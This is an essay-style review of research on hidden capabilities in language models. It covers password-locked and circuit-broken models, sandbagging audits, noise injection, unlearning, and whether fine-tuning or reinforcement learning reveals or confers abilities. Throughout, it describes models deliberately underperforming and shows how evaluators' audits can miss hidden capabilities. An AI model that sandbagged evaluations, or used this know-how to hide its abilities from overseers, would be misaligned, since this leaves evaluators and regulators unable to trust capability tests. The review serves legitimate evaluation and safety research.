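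Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced these models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They informally define a model as *exhibiting* a capability if it responds well to typical inputs for the task, and as *possessing* it if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't supply the capability. If the task is translating single French words, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French-English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that works. Their definition of possessing a capability is close to the any-elicitation reading of "can", limited to prompts.

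### Restoring performance without the password

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about seven billion weights to imitate much weaker models unless given a password. The tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with code, and answering MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The team then fine-tuned the locked models on correct answers, without the password.

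For the tasks with long answers, one example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples did little better than four. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives a model much less to learn from than a whole program. Training on one kind of problem usually restored performance on others too. When a model had locks on both code and mathematics, training on examples from one restored performance on the other, even if each had its own password. The evidence from models with separate passwords is a little weaker, because those locks worked less well in the first place.

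Fine-tuning on poor examples recovered only part of the hidden capability. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but stayed below their own level with the password, however many examples they got. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which relied on fine-tuning with answers from an earlier Claude.

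Greenblatt and colleagues used reinforcement learning for cases where an evaluator can recognise a correct answer but has none to show the model. They had the model produce its own answers and trained it on the better ones. This training recovered most of the performance on code and code criticism but did worse on mathematics, because the locked model imitated a weak model that was so bad at mathematics that there was little to reinforce. One version of the training used 50 rounds of 640 attempts, or 32,000 in total. If a locked model got one answer in 100,000 right, there would be a 73% chance that all of those attempts were wrong, so even training that changes the weights can miss a capability the model has.

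### A sturdier way of hiding

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding hidden capabilities in ordinary password-locked models and in a more robust kind based on circuit-breaking. Ordinary locking teaches a model to output a weaker model's answers, while circuit-breaking disrupts the internal states that would normally lead to a good answer.

The researchers compared fine-tuning with prompting and steering, which alters a model's internal states while it runs. The prompting techniques included giving solved examples and prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden capability from both kinds of model, though with more difficulty from the circuit-broken ones, while steering failed. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the capability that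 circuit-breaking had hidden. The researchers recommend fine-tuning when possible and otherwise combining several prompting techniques.

Code may have been harder because its answers are longer. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so a prompt only has to get the model past one step. A program takes hundreds of tokens, and the disruption can return at any of them. Fine-tuning changes the weights that cause the disruption, so its effect lasts for the whole answer.

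Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) retested both kinds of model in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. ("Sandbagging" means deliberately doing worse on a test.) They used two versions of a model called Mistral, one with training to follow instructions ("instruct") and one without ("base"). These are the percentages of correct answers they measured:

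| Technique | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Prefilled opening | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Random noise in the weights | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
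| Training a few selected components | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

An evaluator who used only five solved examples would find the capability in both password-locked models but would report that the circuit-broken models were close to guessing among four options. Fine-tuning did better than solved examples on the circuit-broken models and much worse on the password-locked ones. This seems to contradict Greenblatt and colleagues' results, but Niyigaba and colleagues used only a few training examples from MMLU, for which Greenblatt and colleagues had needed hundreds. Niyigaba and colleagues' own technique, in the last row, trains only the components whose connections with related components weaken most when the model underperforms. It was the most consistent of the six techniques, but none came first on all four models.

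The row for random noise shows less improvement than earlier work would suggest. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) found that small random changes to the weights could multiply a locked model's score by three on one test and five on another. The same changes hardly helped when the password was in the prompt. Random noise contains no information about mathematics, so it can't have taught the models anything, and it most likely damaged the lock more than the skill. But Tice and colleagues reported the best result from many levels of noise, and when a score starts near zero, even a small gain can multiply it several times. Niyigaba and colleagues chose their settings on separate questions and averaged five trials, which may be why they found so little improvement.

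### An audit without knowing what is hidden

In all of these experiments, the testers knew that the model was hiding a capability. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, removed that advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, two of which hid capabilities, and another team had to work out which ones. After 160 hours of work, without being allowed to train the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. It was over 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was hiding capabilities.

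One of those three was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The auditors expected more from a model of its apparent size and treated its ordinary mistakes as suspicious, but it lacked the capabilities rather than hiding them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes the general point that a latent capability and an absent one may look the same if testers compare only what models do.

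Training helped more. A single correct example restored full performance in both locked models, although the auditors ran out of time to try this on one of them. But a single example also raised some scores for harmless models, one of which gained ten percentage points on difficult science questions. The largest gains were at noughts and crosses, where the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example. With training allowed, the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

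The locked models also scored higher after training than they did with the password. One gained 35 points on a set of hacking puzzles after training on a single example, but only 13 when given the password. Either the password did not bring out everything the model could do, or the training added to what it could do. The score with the password is therefore only a lower bound on the capability, even though researchers treat it as the correct value when they judge other techniques.

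Taylor and colleagues could confirm that a model had a capability, but they had no reliable way to verify that it had lost one. They therefore required every harmless model to stay within five points of its original score. Harmless retraining lowered two models' scores on the hacking puzzles by about ten points, and the team left those results out of the game.

### Whether artificial locks resemble natural gaps

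The experiments refute the rule that a model lacks a capability if it fails under every prompt a tester tries, but they don't show how often the rule goes wrong for models that haven't been deliberately locked. Greenblatt and colleagues list several ways a natural gap between what a model does and what it could do may differ from one created by locking. A password-locked model can follow one simple condition, while a natural gap may depend on the context in complicated ways. The locked model has also been trained specifically to do the task well, so its good answers may be easier to elicit. And since it imitates a weak model that is at least attempting the task, reinforcement learning has more useful attempts to reinforce.

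A critic could add that the lock is superficial, because fine-tuning tends to make shallow changes that are easy to reverse. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models that had to apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned the task before acquiring the lock, while others had the lock from the start of training. The models locked from the start also recovered, but they needed two to four times as many examples. This answers part of the objection, though only for a toy task.

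Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of goals they acquired in training. *How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that an artificial model is informative about natural ones only if it keeps their general abilities.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained only a small part of each model on examples of a behaviour, expecting a model that already had the behaviour to pick it up faster. The technique distinguished five models with artificially hidden behaviours from matched models without them, which ten kinds of prompting had failed to do. It also worked on a natural case, in a Qwen model. An earlier search had found prompts that made the model claim to have run code it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users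 or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable weights, the false claims reached 64% of their level under full training, while the other two behaviours stayed at zero. So artificial cases can be a good guide to natural ones, at least for propensities. It is still unclear whether the same holds for capabilities, because every model they tested was already capable of the behaviours.

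### Whether a locked model has the capability

Suppose a locked model solves 80% of a set of problems with its password and 10% without it. These scores don't settle whether the model can solve the problems when the password is missing, because the answer depends on which account of dispositions and abilities one accepts.

| Account | Verdict without the password | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple conditional analysis | No | It would fail if someone asked |
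| Manley and Wasserman | No, on most ways of counting | Hardly any prompts contain the password |
| Handfield, Bird and Choi | No | The lock is a lasting part of the model |
| Clarke and Ashwell | Yes | The lock masks the capability |
| Harding and Sharadin | Yes | It succeeds under some conditions |
| Voudouris and colleagues | Probably yes | The causal basis is still in the weights |

The disagreement is partly about whether a password is part of the stimulus or a background condition. On the simple analysis, it is part of the stimulus, so the model has one disposition to solve problems that come with the password and another to fail at problems that don't. Harding and Sharadin would treat it as a background condition, like a helpful wording. Their reason for excluding hints doesn't apply, because the password doesn't contain the answers.

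Their protocol could still give the wrong verdict if the evaluator doesn't know the password. In one question from Taylor and colleagues, a list of objects includes eleven musical instruments. One of the locked models counted eleven with the password and eight without it. A weaker model could make the same mistake, and the answer would probably change if someone added a violin to the list. The test for attempts would then treat the answer as a failed attempt to count the instruments. This would lower the model's score, whereas a refusal would be left out of it.

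The same imitation would mislead a tester who used Voudouris and colleagues' approach. If she plotted success against difficulty without giving the model the password, the curve would resemble the weaker model's, and any extrapolation to dangerous tasks would be far too low. Their distinction between demands and incentives doesn't help her much, because a password neither makes a problem easier nor gives the model a reason to solve it.

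The results with random noise give some support to Clarke and Ashwell, who accept intrinsic masks, because noise carries no information about the task but can weaken the lock and leave much of the skill intact. Similarly, Greenblatt and colleagues found that training a locked model on the *weak* model's answers slightly raised its score on two of four tasks. The case is less clear for circuit-broken models, in which the hiding disrupts the states that the skill depends on. Handfield and Bird could accept all of this and reply that noise and training produce a different model, which has a disposition that the locked one lacked.

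The accounts also differ on whether it matters that anyone knows the password. If everyone forgot it, the weights would stay the same, and the model could still solve the problems by Harding and Sharadin's definition. But the best score found by searching over prompts would fall to about 10%, because a search would be unlikely to find a random ten-token password. Someone who could fine-tune the model might not need the password, because training on one good example might be enough. An official deciding whether to release the weights should therefore count the capability as present, whichever account of dispositions is right.

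## Fine-tuning experiments and whether training reveals or confers a capability

When a password-locked model regains its score after training on one correct example, the researchers know that the training revealed an existing capability, because they hid it themselves. Nobody has comparable knowledge of an ordinary model. If one succeeds after fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, the training may have revealed a capability or created it. If it created the capability, the test worked like the electro-fink, a device that makes a dead wire live just as something touches it.

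Unlike Martin's wire, a model can be copied, so the evaluator can keep an untouched version for comparison. Harding and Sharadin treat the tuned weights as a second model. They see no difference in kind between fine-tuning a model and training a new one that starts from the old one's weights. On their view, success after fine-tuning shows what the new model can do and is only indirect evidence about the old one.

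### Being able to learn and being able to do

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle distinguishes two ways of being able to know something. A person who has never studied grammar is able to know it because human beings can learn such things. Someone who has studied it can use it whenever she likes, even if she is now thinking about something else. For example, almost every infant is able to learn Finnish, though hardly any can speak it.

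Vetter makes a similar distinction in her book *Potentiality* (2015). Someone who has never touched a violin lacks the potentiality to play it but may have the potentiality to acquire that ability, which Vetter calls an iterated potentiality. She needs iterated potentialities because she wants to explain everything that is possible by the potentialities of things, and much of what is possible is several steps away from anything they can do now.

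A network with random weights has an iterated potentiality to translate Finnish, because training could turn it into a translator. "Could be trained to" is a much weaker claim than "can", and it is true of almost any large enough network. The widest reading of "can", which allows light further training, is equally weak without a limit on that training.

### Cost, information, transfer and controls

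Harding and Sharadin suggest a limit based on how much computing the fine-tuning takes. If a model succeeds after fine-tuning that used very little computing compared with its original training, they treat this as some evidence that it already had the ability. They add that the amount of computing required could measure how hard a capability is to elicit.

But a small amount of fine-tuning can also teach a model something new. A large model can learn an invented person's birthday from a few repetitions, without having known the date beforehand. The ratio of fine-tuning to original training can also be misleading. If the developer had doubled the original training by adding irrelevant text, the same fine-tuning would give half the ratio, although the model might be no closer to the capability.

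The birthday is easy to learn because the training examples contain it. This suggests measuring how much information the examples supply. If they supply far less than the task requires, the rest must have been in the weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the idea precise by defining a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score. Let C(X) be that length for task X when the program starts from nothing, and C(X | M) the length when it may use model M. One way to express the model's contribution is then

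C(X) − C(X | M).

Programs of a few kilobytes were enough to get strong results from pre-trained models (those that have had only the main training on huge amounts of text) in mathematical reasoning, translation and following instructions. In checkpoints saved during training, strong performance often required a program of megabytes or gigabytes after pre-training, but less than a kilobyte after the later training.

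These lengths are upper limits, because there may be shorter programs that nobody has found. A more serious problem is that some tasks need only a short program, whether or not the system already had the capability. A few hundred bytes of code will make a computer sort a list, but that hardly shows that the computer could sort lists before anyone installed the code.

An evaluator can also look for transfer. If training on some tasks improves performance on others that the examples contain no information about, the examples can't have taught those others. This test works well for isolated facts, since knowing the year of a battle doesn't help anyone work out when someone founded a bank. It works badly for skills, because newly learned skills also transfer. For example, a child who learns long division from thirty exercises can usually do another one.

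The remaining way to test whether training reveals or confers a capability is to give the same training to a control model known to lack it. If the control does just as well, the result gives no reason to think the original model already had the capability. Controls are expensive, though, because developers usually have to train them from scratch on filtered text. The filtering may also remove too much. Text with no multiplication probably contains less arithmetic of every kind, so a model trained on it may learn multiplication more slowly.

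These criteria can disagree, for instance about the invented model that went from 12% of three-digit products right, with its best prompt, to 90% after fine-tuning. Suppose the training used 300 examples, such as 417 × 236 = 98,412, and produced these results:

| Criterion | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One millionth of the original training | Revealed |
| Information | 300 answers, at most about 750 bytes | Undecided |
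| Transfer | Four-digit products rise from 2% to 4% | Conferred |
| Control | A model that never saw multiplication reaches 35% | Mostly revealed |

The information criterion does not settle this case. Each answer has at most six digits, or about 20 bits, so 300 answers contain about 750 bytes. A table of all 810,000 products would take about two megabytes, so the examples could not have supplied it. But a program for long multiplication fits easily into 750 bytes, so the examples might have been enough to specify the method.

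The poor transfer suggests the model didn't acquire the general method. Three-digit long multiplication takes nine single-digit products and four-digit multiplication takes sixteen. If errors occurred only in these steps and were equally likely in each, a model that got 90% of the shorter problems right would get about 83% of the longer ones right, far more than the observed 4%. But a hidden ability that existed before training can also be narrow, so poor transfer can't show that training conferred the ability.

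The control is the most informative of the four because it received the same examples and ended 55 points lower. The original weights must have contained something useful that the control's lacked. That may have been only part of what multiplication requires, such as the times tables without a way of combining them. In that case, Lewis's reformed analysis implies that the model could not multiply before fine-tuning, because the analysis requires everything the model itself contributes to be present already.

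### Whether a thousand examples only change style

Much of the debate goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023), which proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis". The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with users.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens. People compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other systems, and judged them at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as those of Google's Bard in 58%. A version of the same model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples did worse, so the number of examples wasn't what mattered most. The researchers also picked out 20 prompts whose format was unlike anything in the training set, and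 rated 45% of the answers excellent and 20% failures.

A thousand examples can't contain the facts needed to answer questions on everything from parenting to alternate history, so most of the knowledge must have come from pre-training. But the later training may still have changed more than the style. People's preferences between answers to open-ended prompts are also a poor measure of skills like mathematics, where a well-written answer may be wrong.

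*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a particular task, either school mathematics problems or questions that take several steps to answer. The task-specific models did far better at those tasks. Small training sets can therefore change more than a model's style, but the result doesn't settle whether the mathematics examples taught the model to solve such problems or brought out an ability it already had. A control model that had never seen school mathematics would have helped to settle this.

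### Old abilities under a thin wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) used models small enough for researchers to know what the models had learned. They defined a capability partly by what happens inside the model. A model counted as having a capability if a simple linear calculation on its internal states at some layer gave the right result, regardless of the model's output.

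In one experiment, a model first learned to count how often certain letters, mostly *a*, occurred in a string. Jain and colleagues then trained it to count *b*, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. When *b* had been rare in the original training, the model seems to have gone on counting *a* and added one, and it did badly on strings without that pattern. Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper". After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons was enough to improve the model's counting of *a* again.

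They also retrained such models on the original task. Models whose original training data often included *b* relearned to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those whose data rarely included it took about 3,000. A control that had never learned to count *a* took 4,500 steps, and learned only with a higher learning rate, which makes larger changes to the weights at each step.

The same team trained language models to write simple stories, some with plot twists, and then trained them not to write twists. They used three methods at two learning rates, which gave six models, and then trained all six to write twists again. After 30 steps, the six models included a twist in 44% to 88% of their stories, compared with 31% for a control whose original training had included no twists. After 3,000 steps, the control had reached 81% and the six models were between 75% and 94%.

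Some of this difference is misleading, because four of the six models were still writing twists in 31% to 69% of their stories when the retraining began. Only two started at 12%, like the control. Those two reached 56% and 44% after 30 steps, and 69% and 81% after 300, when the control was at 44%. This supports a real head start, though a smaller one. Most of the percentages are whole sixteenths, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories, so the gap between 44% and 31% would be two stories.

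After long training, the final score alone can be misleading. The control eventually succeeded too, and by then it was much like the models that had once written twists, although it never had. Evidence of a retained ability comes from the early part of the curve.

### Latent and absent capabilities

Steering can also bring out an ability, without changing the weights. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) call a capability "latent" if prompting or steering can elicit it and "absent" if the model needs training to acquire it.

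They recorded a model's internal states when it was prompted to reason step by step and when it was prompted to give only the answer. They took the average difference as a direction, translated it to fit the internal states of another model in the same family, and added it to those states while that model worked. The table gives the percentage of school mathematics problems in the GSM8K set that were answered correctly.

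| Model | Answer only | Answer only, with steering | Prompt for step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion weights | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 10.0 | 63.4 | 53.8 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 |

(For OLMo-2, the figure is for a direction taken from a smaller model. One taken from a larger model gave 36.1.)

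Steering helped a great deal in the three models that also did well when asked to reason, and hardly at all in the small Gemma model. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that steering can elicit a latent capability but can't create an absent one. This is partly true by definition, since they call a capability latent when steering or prompting can elicit it. However, steering and prompting succeed and fail in the same models, and this evidence doesn't depend on the definition.

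The failures are harder to interpret than the successes, because steering had also failed on Hofstätter and colleagues' locked models, which certainly had the capability. A model that doesn't respond to steering may therefore still have the capability being tested. A direction taken from a model with more training may also add information, as training examples can. In another test, a direction derived from a smaller Qwen3 model and its further-trained version raised a 14-billion-weight model's score on a set of mathematics questions from 61.1% to 71.3%. The large model's own further-trained version scored 67.8%. By the paper's definitions, this ability depended on further training, yet steering elicited it without further training of the large model. Balasubramanian and colleagues accept that those definitions are incomplete.

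### Unlearned knowledge and knowledge never acquired

Developers sometimes try to make a model lose knowledge by further training, which researchers call unlearning. If it works, the model should resemble one that never had the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact condition for success:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0.

Y is the answer to a question, θ is the weights before unlearning, and U(θ) is the weights afterwards. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, the condition means that the final weights would not differ systematically if the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948.

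To test whether unlearning removes facts from a model's weights, Deeb and Roger took sets of facts that are hard to infer from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. For knowledge from pre-training, accuracy on the held-out facts returned to at least 88% of what the original model achieved after the same retraining. This was true of all three unlearning methods they tested, at settings that did little damage to the model's other knowledge. The retraining hadn't included the held-out answers, so most of them must still have been in the weights.

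They also ran a control on randomly generated birthdays. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, where guessing among four options gives 25%. So practice with the format adds little. But the control covers only the birthdays, and a model might narrow down the year of a real event from general knowledge.

The birthdays were also the exception to the main result. Models had learned them in fine-tuning, and after two of the three unlearning methods, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy. Deeb and Roger suspect that what a model learns in fine-tuning is superficial and easy to reverse. If they are right, tests that teach a model invented facts and then remove them will make unlearning look more thorough than it is. The retraining test can also miss facts that remain in the model, since a method that hid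 each fact separately might defeat it. It doesn't suit skills such as coding, because practice on some coding tasks inevitably helps with others.

A stronger control would be a model that never saw the real material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to hazardous biology. The filtered models resisted acquiring the knowledge through as much as 300 million tokens of later training on such material. Models whose knowledge the researchers had suppressed after pre-training resisted less than a tenth as much. Later training on *unrelated* text quickly undid the suppression but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

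The result with unrelated text is the clearest case in this literature of training that reveals a capability rather than conferring one. General encyclopedia articles don't teach the missing biology, and practice alone didn't raise the filtered models' scores, so whatever knowledge the suppressed models regained had been there throughout.

O'Brien and colleagues' figures also show how hard it is to set a threshold for how much fine-tuning can count as revealing a capability. The 300 million tokens of fine-tuning amount to about 0.055% of the 550 billion in the original training. If the filtered models had learned everything by the end, a rule that counted anything below 1% as "revealed" would have wrongly implied that they had the knowledge before fine-tuning.

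Filtered models still did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They could still read and use such material and lacked only the facts, so whether they "can answer" these questions depends on whether the test is open-book.

In another experiment, training on deliberately false documents about the topic often raised the filtered models' scores. False documents shouldn't teach true facts, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test. They had already found that always choosing the longest option scored 46% on the original version of their main benchmark. Training may thus raise a score without revealing or conferring the capability, and an evaluator should check for this before asking which of the two it did.

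According to *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, methods that change the weights assume that a model's answers to a set of questions are enough to show what knowledge remains. It adds that intervening only while the model runs may suppress the output but leave the underlying representation intact.

### A sharp line or a difference of degree

Harding and Sharadin's remark that fine-tuning and original training differ only in degree suggests that revealing a capability and conferring one also differ only in degree. The experiments with skills mostly support this view. Jain and colleagues' models relearned faster than their controls, sometimes by a factor of 1.5 and sometimes by ten or more, and no particular factor marks the point at which a model already had the ability. The length of the shortest program also varies continuously, from under a kilobyte to gigabytes.

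The opposing view, that a single criterion marks the line, is most plausible for facts that nobody could guess. The weights carry either some information about the answer or none, and Deeb and Roger's condition puts the line exactly at zero. A model with partial knowledge, such as one whose weights narrow a date to one decade, is still above zero, even though it would often give the wrong year.

That solution doesn't extend to skills, because nearly any trained network contains something relevant to multiplication, even if only a familiarity with digits. If any amount above zero were enough, nearly every network would count as able to multiply. It therefore seems better to report a model's head start, meaning how much less training it needs than a matched control to reach the same score. Evaluators could then say, for example, that a model reached 90% after 300 examples and its control after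 20,000, without claiming that the model could multiply before fine-tuning.

Releasing a model's weights is riskier if dangerous knowledge is latent in the model than if it is absent. Training on harmless text may be enough to recover latent knowledge. If the knowledge is absent, someone who wants to misuse the model needs training material that contains it, possibly a lot of it.

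## Repeated sampling before and after reinforcement learning

In fine-tuning, someone supplies worked examples, which may contain the method the model later uses. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards mostly avoids this problem because the model trains on its own answers. It samples several answers to each problem, and a program marks them by comparing the final result with a known solution or by running tests on code. Training then changes the weights to make successful answers more probable and the others less probable.

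In GRPO, a widely used version, the change depends on each answer's "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group.

If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two answers out of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is 0. The model therefore learns nothing directly from a problem until it gets at least one answer right.

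To test whether reinforcement learning reveals existing abilities or adds new ones, researchers sample many answers from the base model (the model before this training) and many from the trained model. If any of the base model's samples contains the correct answer, training may only have made that answer more likely.

### Where the base model overtakes the trained one

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They used six sets of math problems and ran similar tests on code and on problems with images. The maximum number of attempts per problem, k, was usually between 128 and 1,024.

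The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally caught up and overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, one of the mathematics sets, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. The crossing also appeared gradually during training. These are the percentages of new olympiad-level problems that the smallest Qwen model solved:

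| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Yue and colleagues describe the crossing as consistent across all benchmarks, but their tables contain exceptions. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, each of six training algorithms produced a model that scored 0.2 to 1.2 points higher than the base model at k = 256. Only longer training brought the score below the base model's.

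Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME24, 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a stretch of about 50 coding problems, another Qwen model solved 23 before training and 20 after, including one it had missed before. They conclude that this kind of training makes models find solutions more efficiently but doesn't take their reasoning beyond the base model's limits. The test can detect an expansion, since a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, stayed clearly ahead of its base model as k grew.

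### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Random guessing would produce at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts on about 64% of problems, or about 19 out of 30. Language models don't guess this way, but when answers are short, a single success in so many attempts is weak evidence that a model can solve the problem. Code is harder to guess because a program has to pass every test.

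Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems, those that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On AIME24, excluding problems that looked easy to guess, the base model solved seven of these. It had at least one sound solution to five of the seven, and one other case was unclear. The trained model had sound solutions to four of its six. So luck doesn't explain most of the base model's successes here, although the sample is very small.

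Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that an attempt should count only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on mathematics, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem. When they marked only the answers, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained model stayed ahead at every number of attempts on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. It had no clear advantage on two easier sets and showed no improvement on the Minerva set, which contains many physics problems.

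A smaller language model judged the reasoning, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it makes mistakes. They had it check each solution several times, but any remaining errors have a larger effect when k is large. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of flawed solutions, and a model produces 50 flawed solutions to a problem, there is a 92% chance that at least one will be accepted. A base model with only one or two sound solutions in a thousand samples may also lose credit for the problem if the judge wrongly rejects them.

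Flawed reasoning is also common after training. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that people checked 117 correct answers from models trained with rewards for correct answers and found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of them.

Wen and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that rewarding a model only for right answers makes sound reasoning more common, as long as sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. Yue and colleagues could accept this, because the proof is about increasing the share of sound solutions, and the formula gives no increase if that share starts at zero.

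### Longer training and other tasks

In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues argue that prolonged training expands what a model can solve. They suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped before the models had really begun to explore. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team found new patterns of reasoning but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. Wen and colleagues also cite Yang Chen and colleagues, who found gains at up to 1,024 attempts and a lasting advantage on a set of coding problems.

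Both sides may be right about different stages of training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that the share of problems a trillion-weight model solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on single attempts kept climbing. The paper interprets this to mean that training first widens the range of problems the model can solve and then makes it more reliable within that range.

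The evidence from tool-using systems is weaker. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), models had 64 attempts at each question, with up to five rounds of searching. In one category, training raised the number of questions solved from 77 to 81, with five gained and one lost. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five.

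### Random and wrong rewards

If training mainly strengthens existing behaviour, even uninformative rewards might sometimes raise a score. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500 and gained the following:

| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
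| The base model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

The coin tosses gave the model no information about which answers were right. But the effect mostly didn't extend to Llama and OLMo models, which improved little or got worse with random rewards. It was also much weaker for Qwen on the 2025 AIME problems, which were written after the model's training data ended.

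In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to GRPO's limit on how far one update can change a token's probability, which they argue favours behaviour that is already common. One such behaviour was writing the reasoning as code without running it, which rose from 65% of answers to over 90%. Before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. If those rates had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points, about half the gain from coin-toss rewards.

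Memorization may explain some of the rest. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and correctly reconstructed the remaining text for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) adds that the standard chat format sharply lowered the Qwen model's score before training, and that much of the apparent gain from training only restored the score it got without that format. On a best-case reading of "can", that part of the gain is not a gain in capability, because a different prompt would have produced it without training.

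Memory and other traits peculiar to Qwen cannot be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of task. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found gains in OLMo on newly generated arithmetic problems. One version's accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after training on questions made of random tokens, accompanied only by the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Without that instruction, its accuracy never rose above 23%.

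However, 68.5% was the best result from 32 runs, and picking the best run by its test score uses information about the right answers that the random rewards did not contain. In another of their experiments, the best of 16 runs gained 43.5 points, but the average gain was 13.7.

Mao and colleagues use such training to measure "reachability", how well a model could perform after a given kind and amount of training. Two versions of OLMo both started at 3.5%, but after training with rewards for correct answers, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%. Reachability is closer to Vetter's iterated potentiality, the potentiality to acquire an ability, than to what either version could already do.

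### Capability as a probability above a threshold

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) define capability by the probability p that a model solves a particular problem in one attempt. They treat a problem as outside the model's capability if p is below about 2.3%, as "feasible" if p is at least 12.5% (an average of at least one success in eight attempts), and as "transitional" if p is in between.

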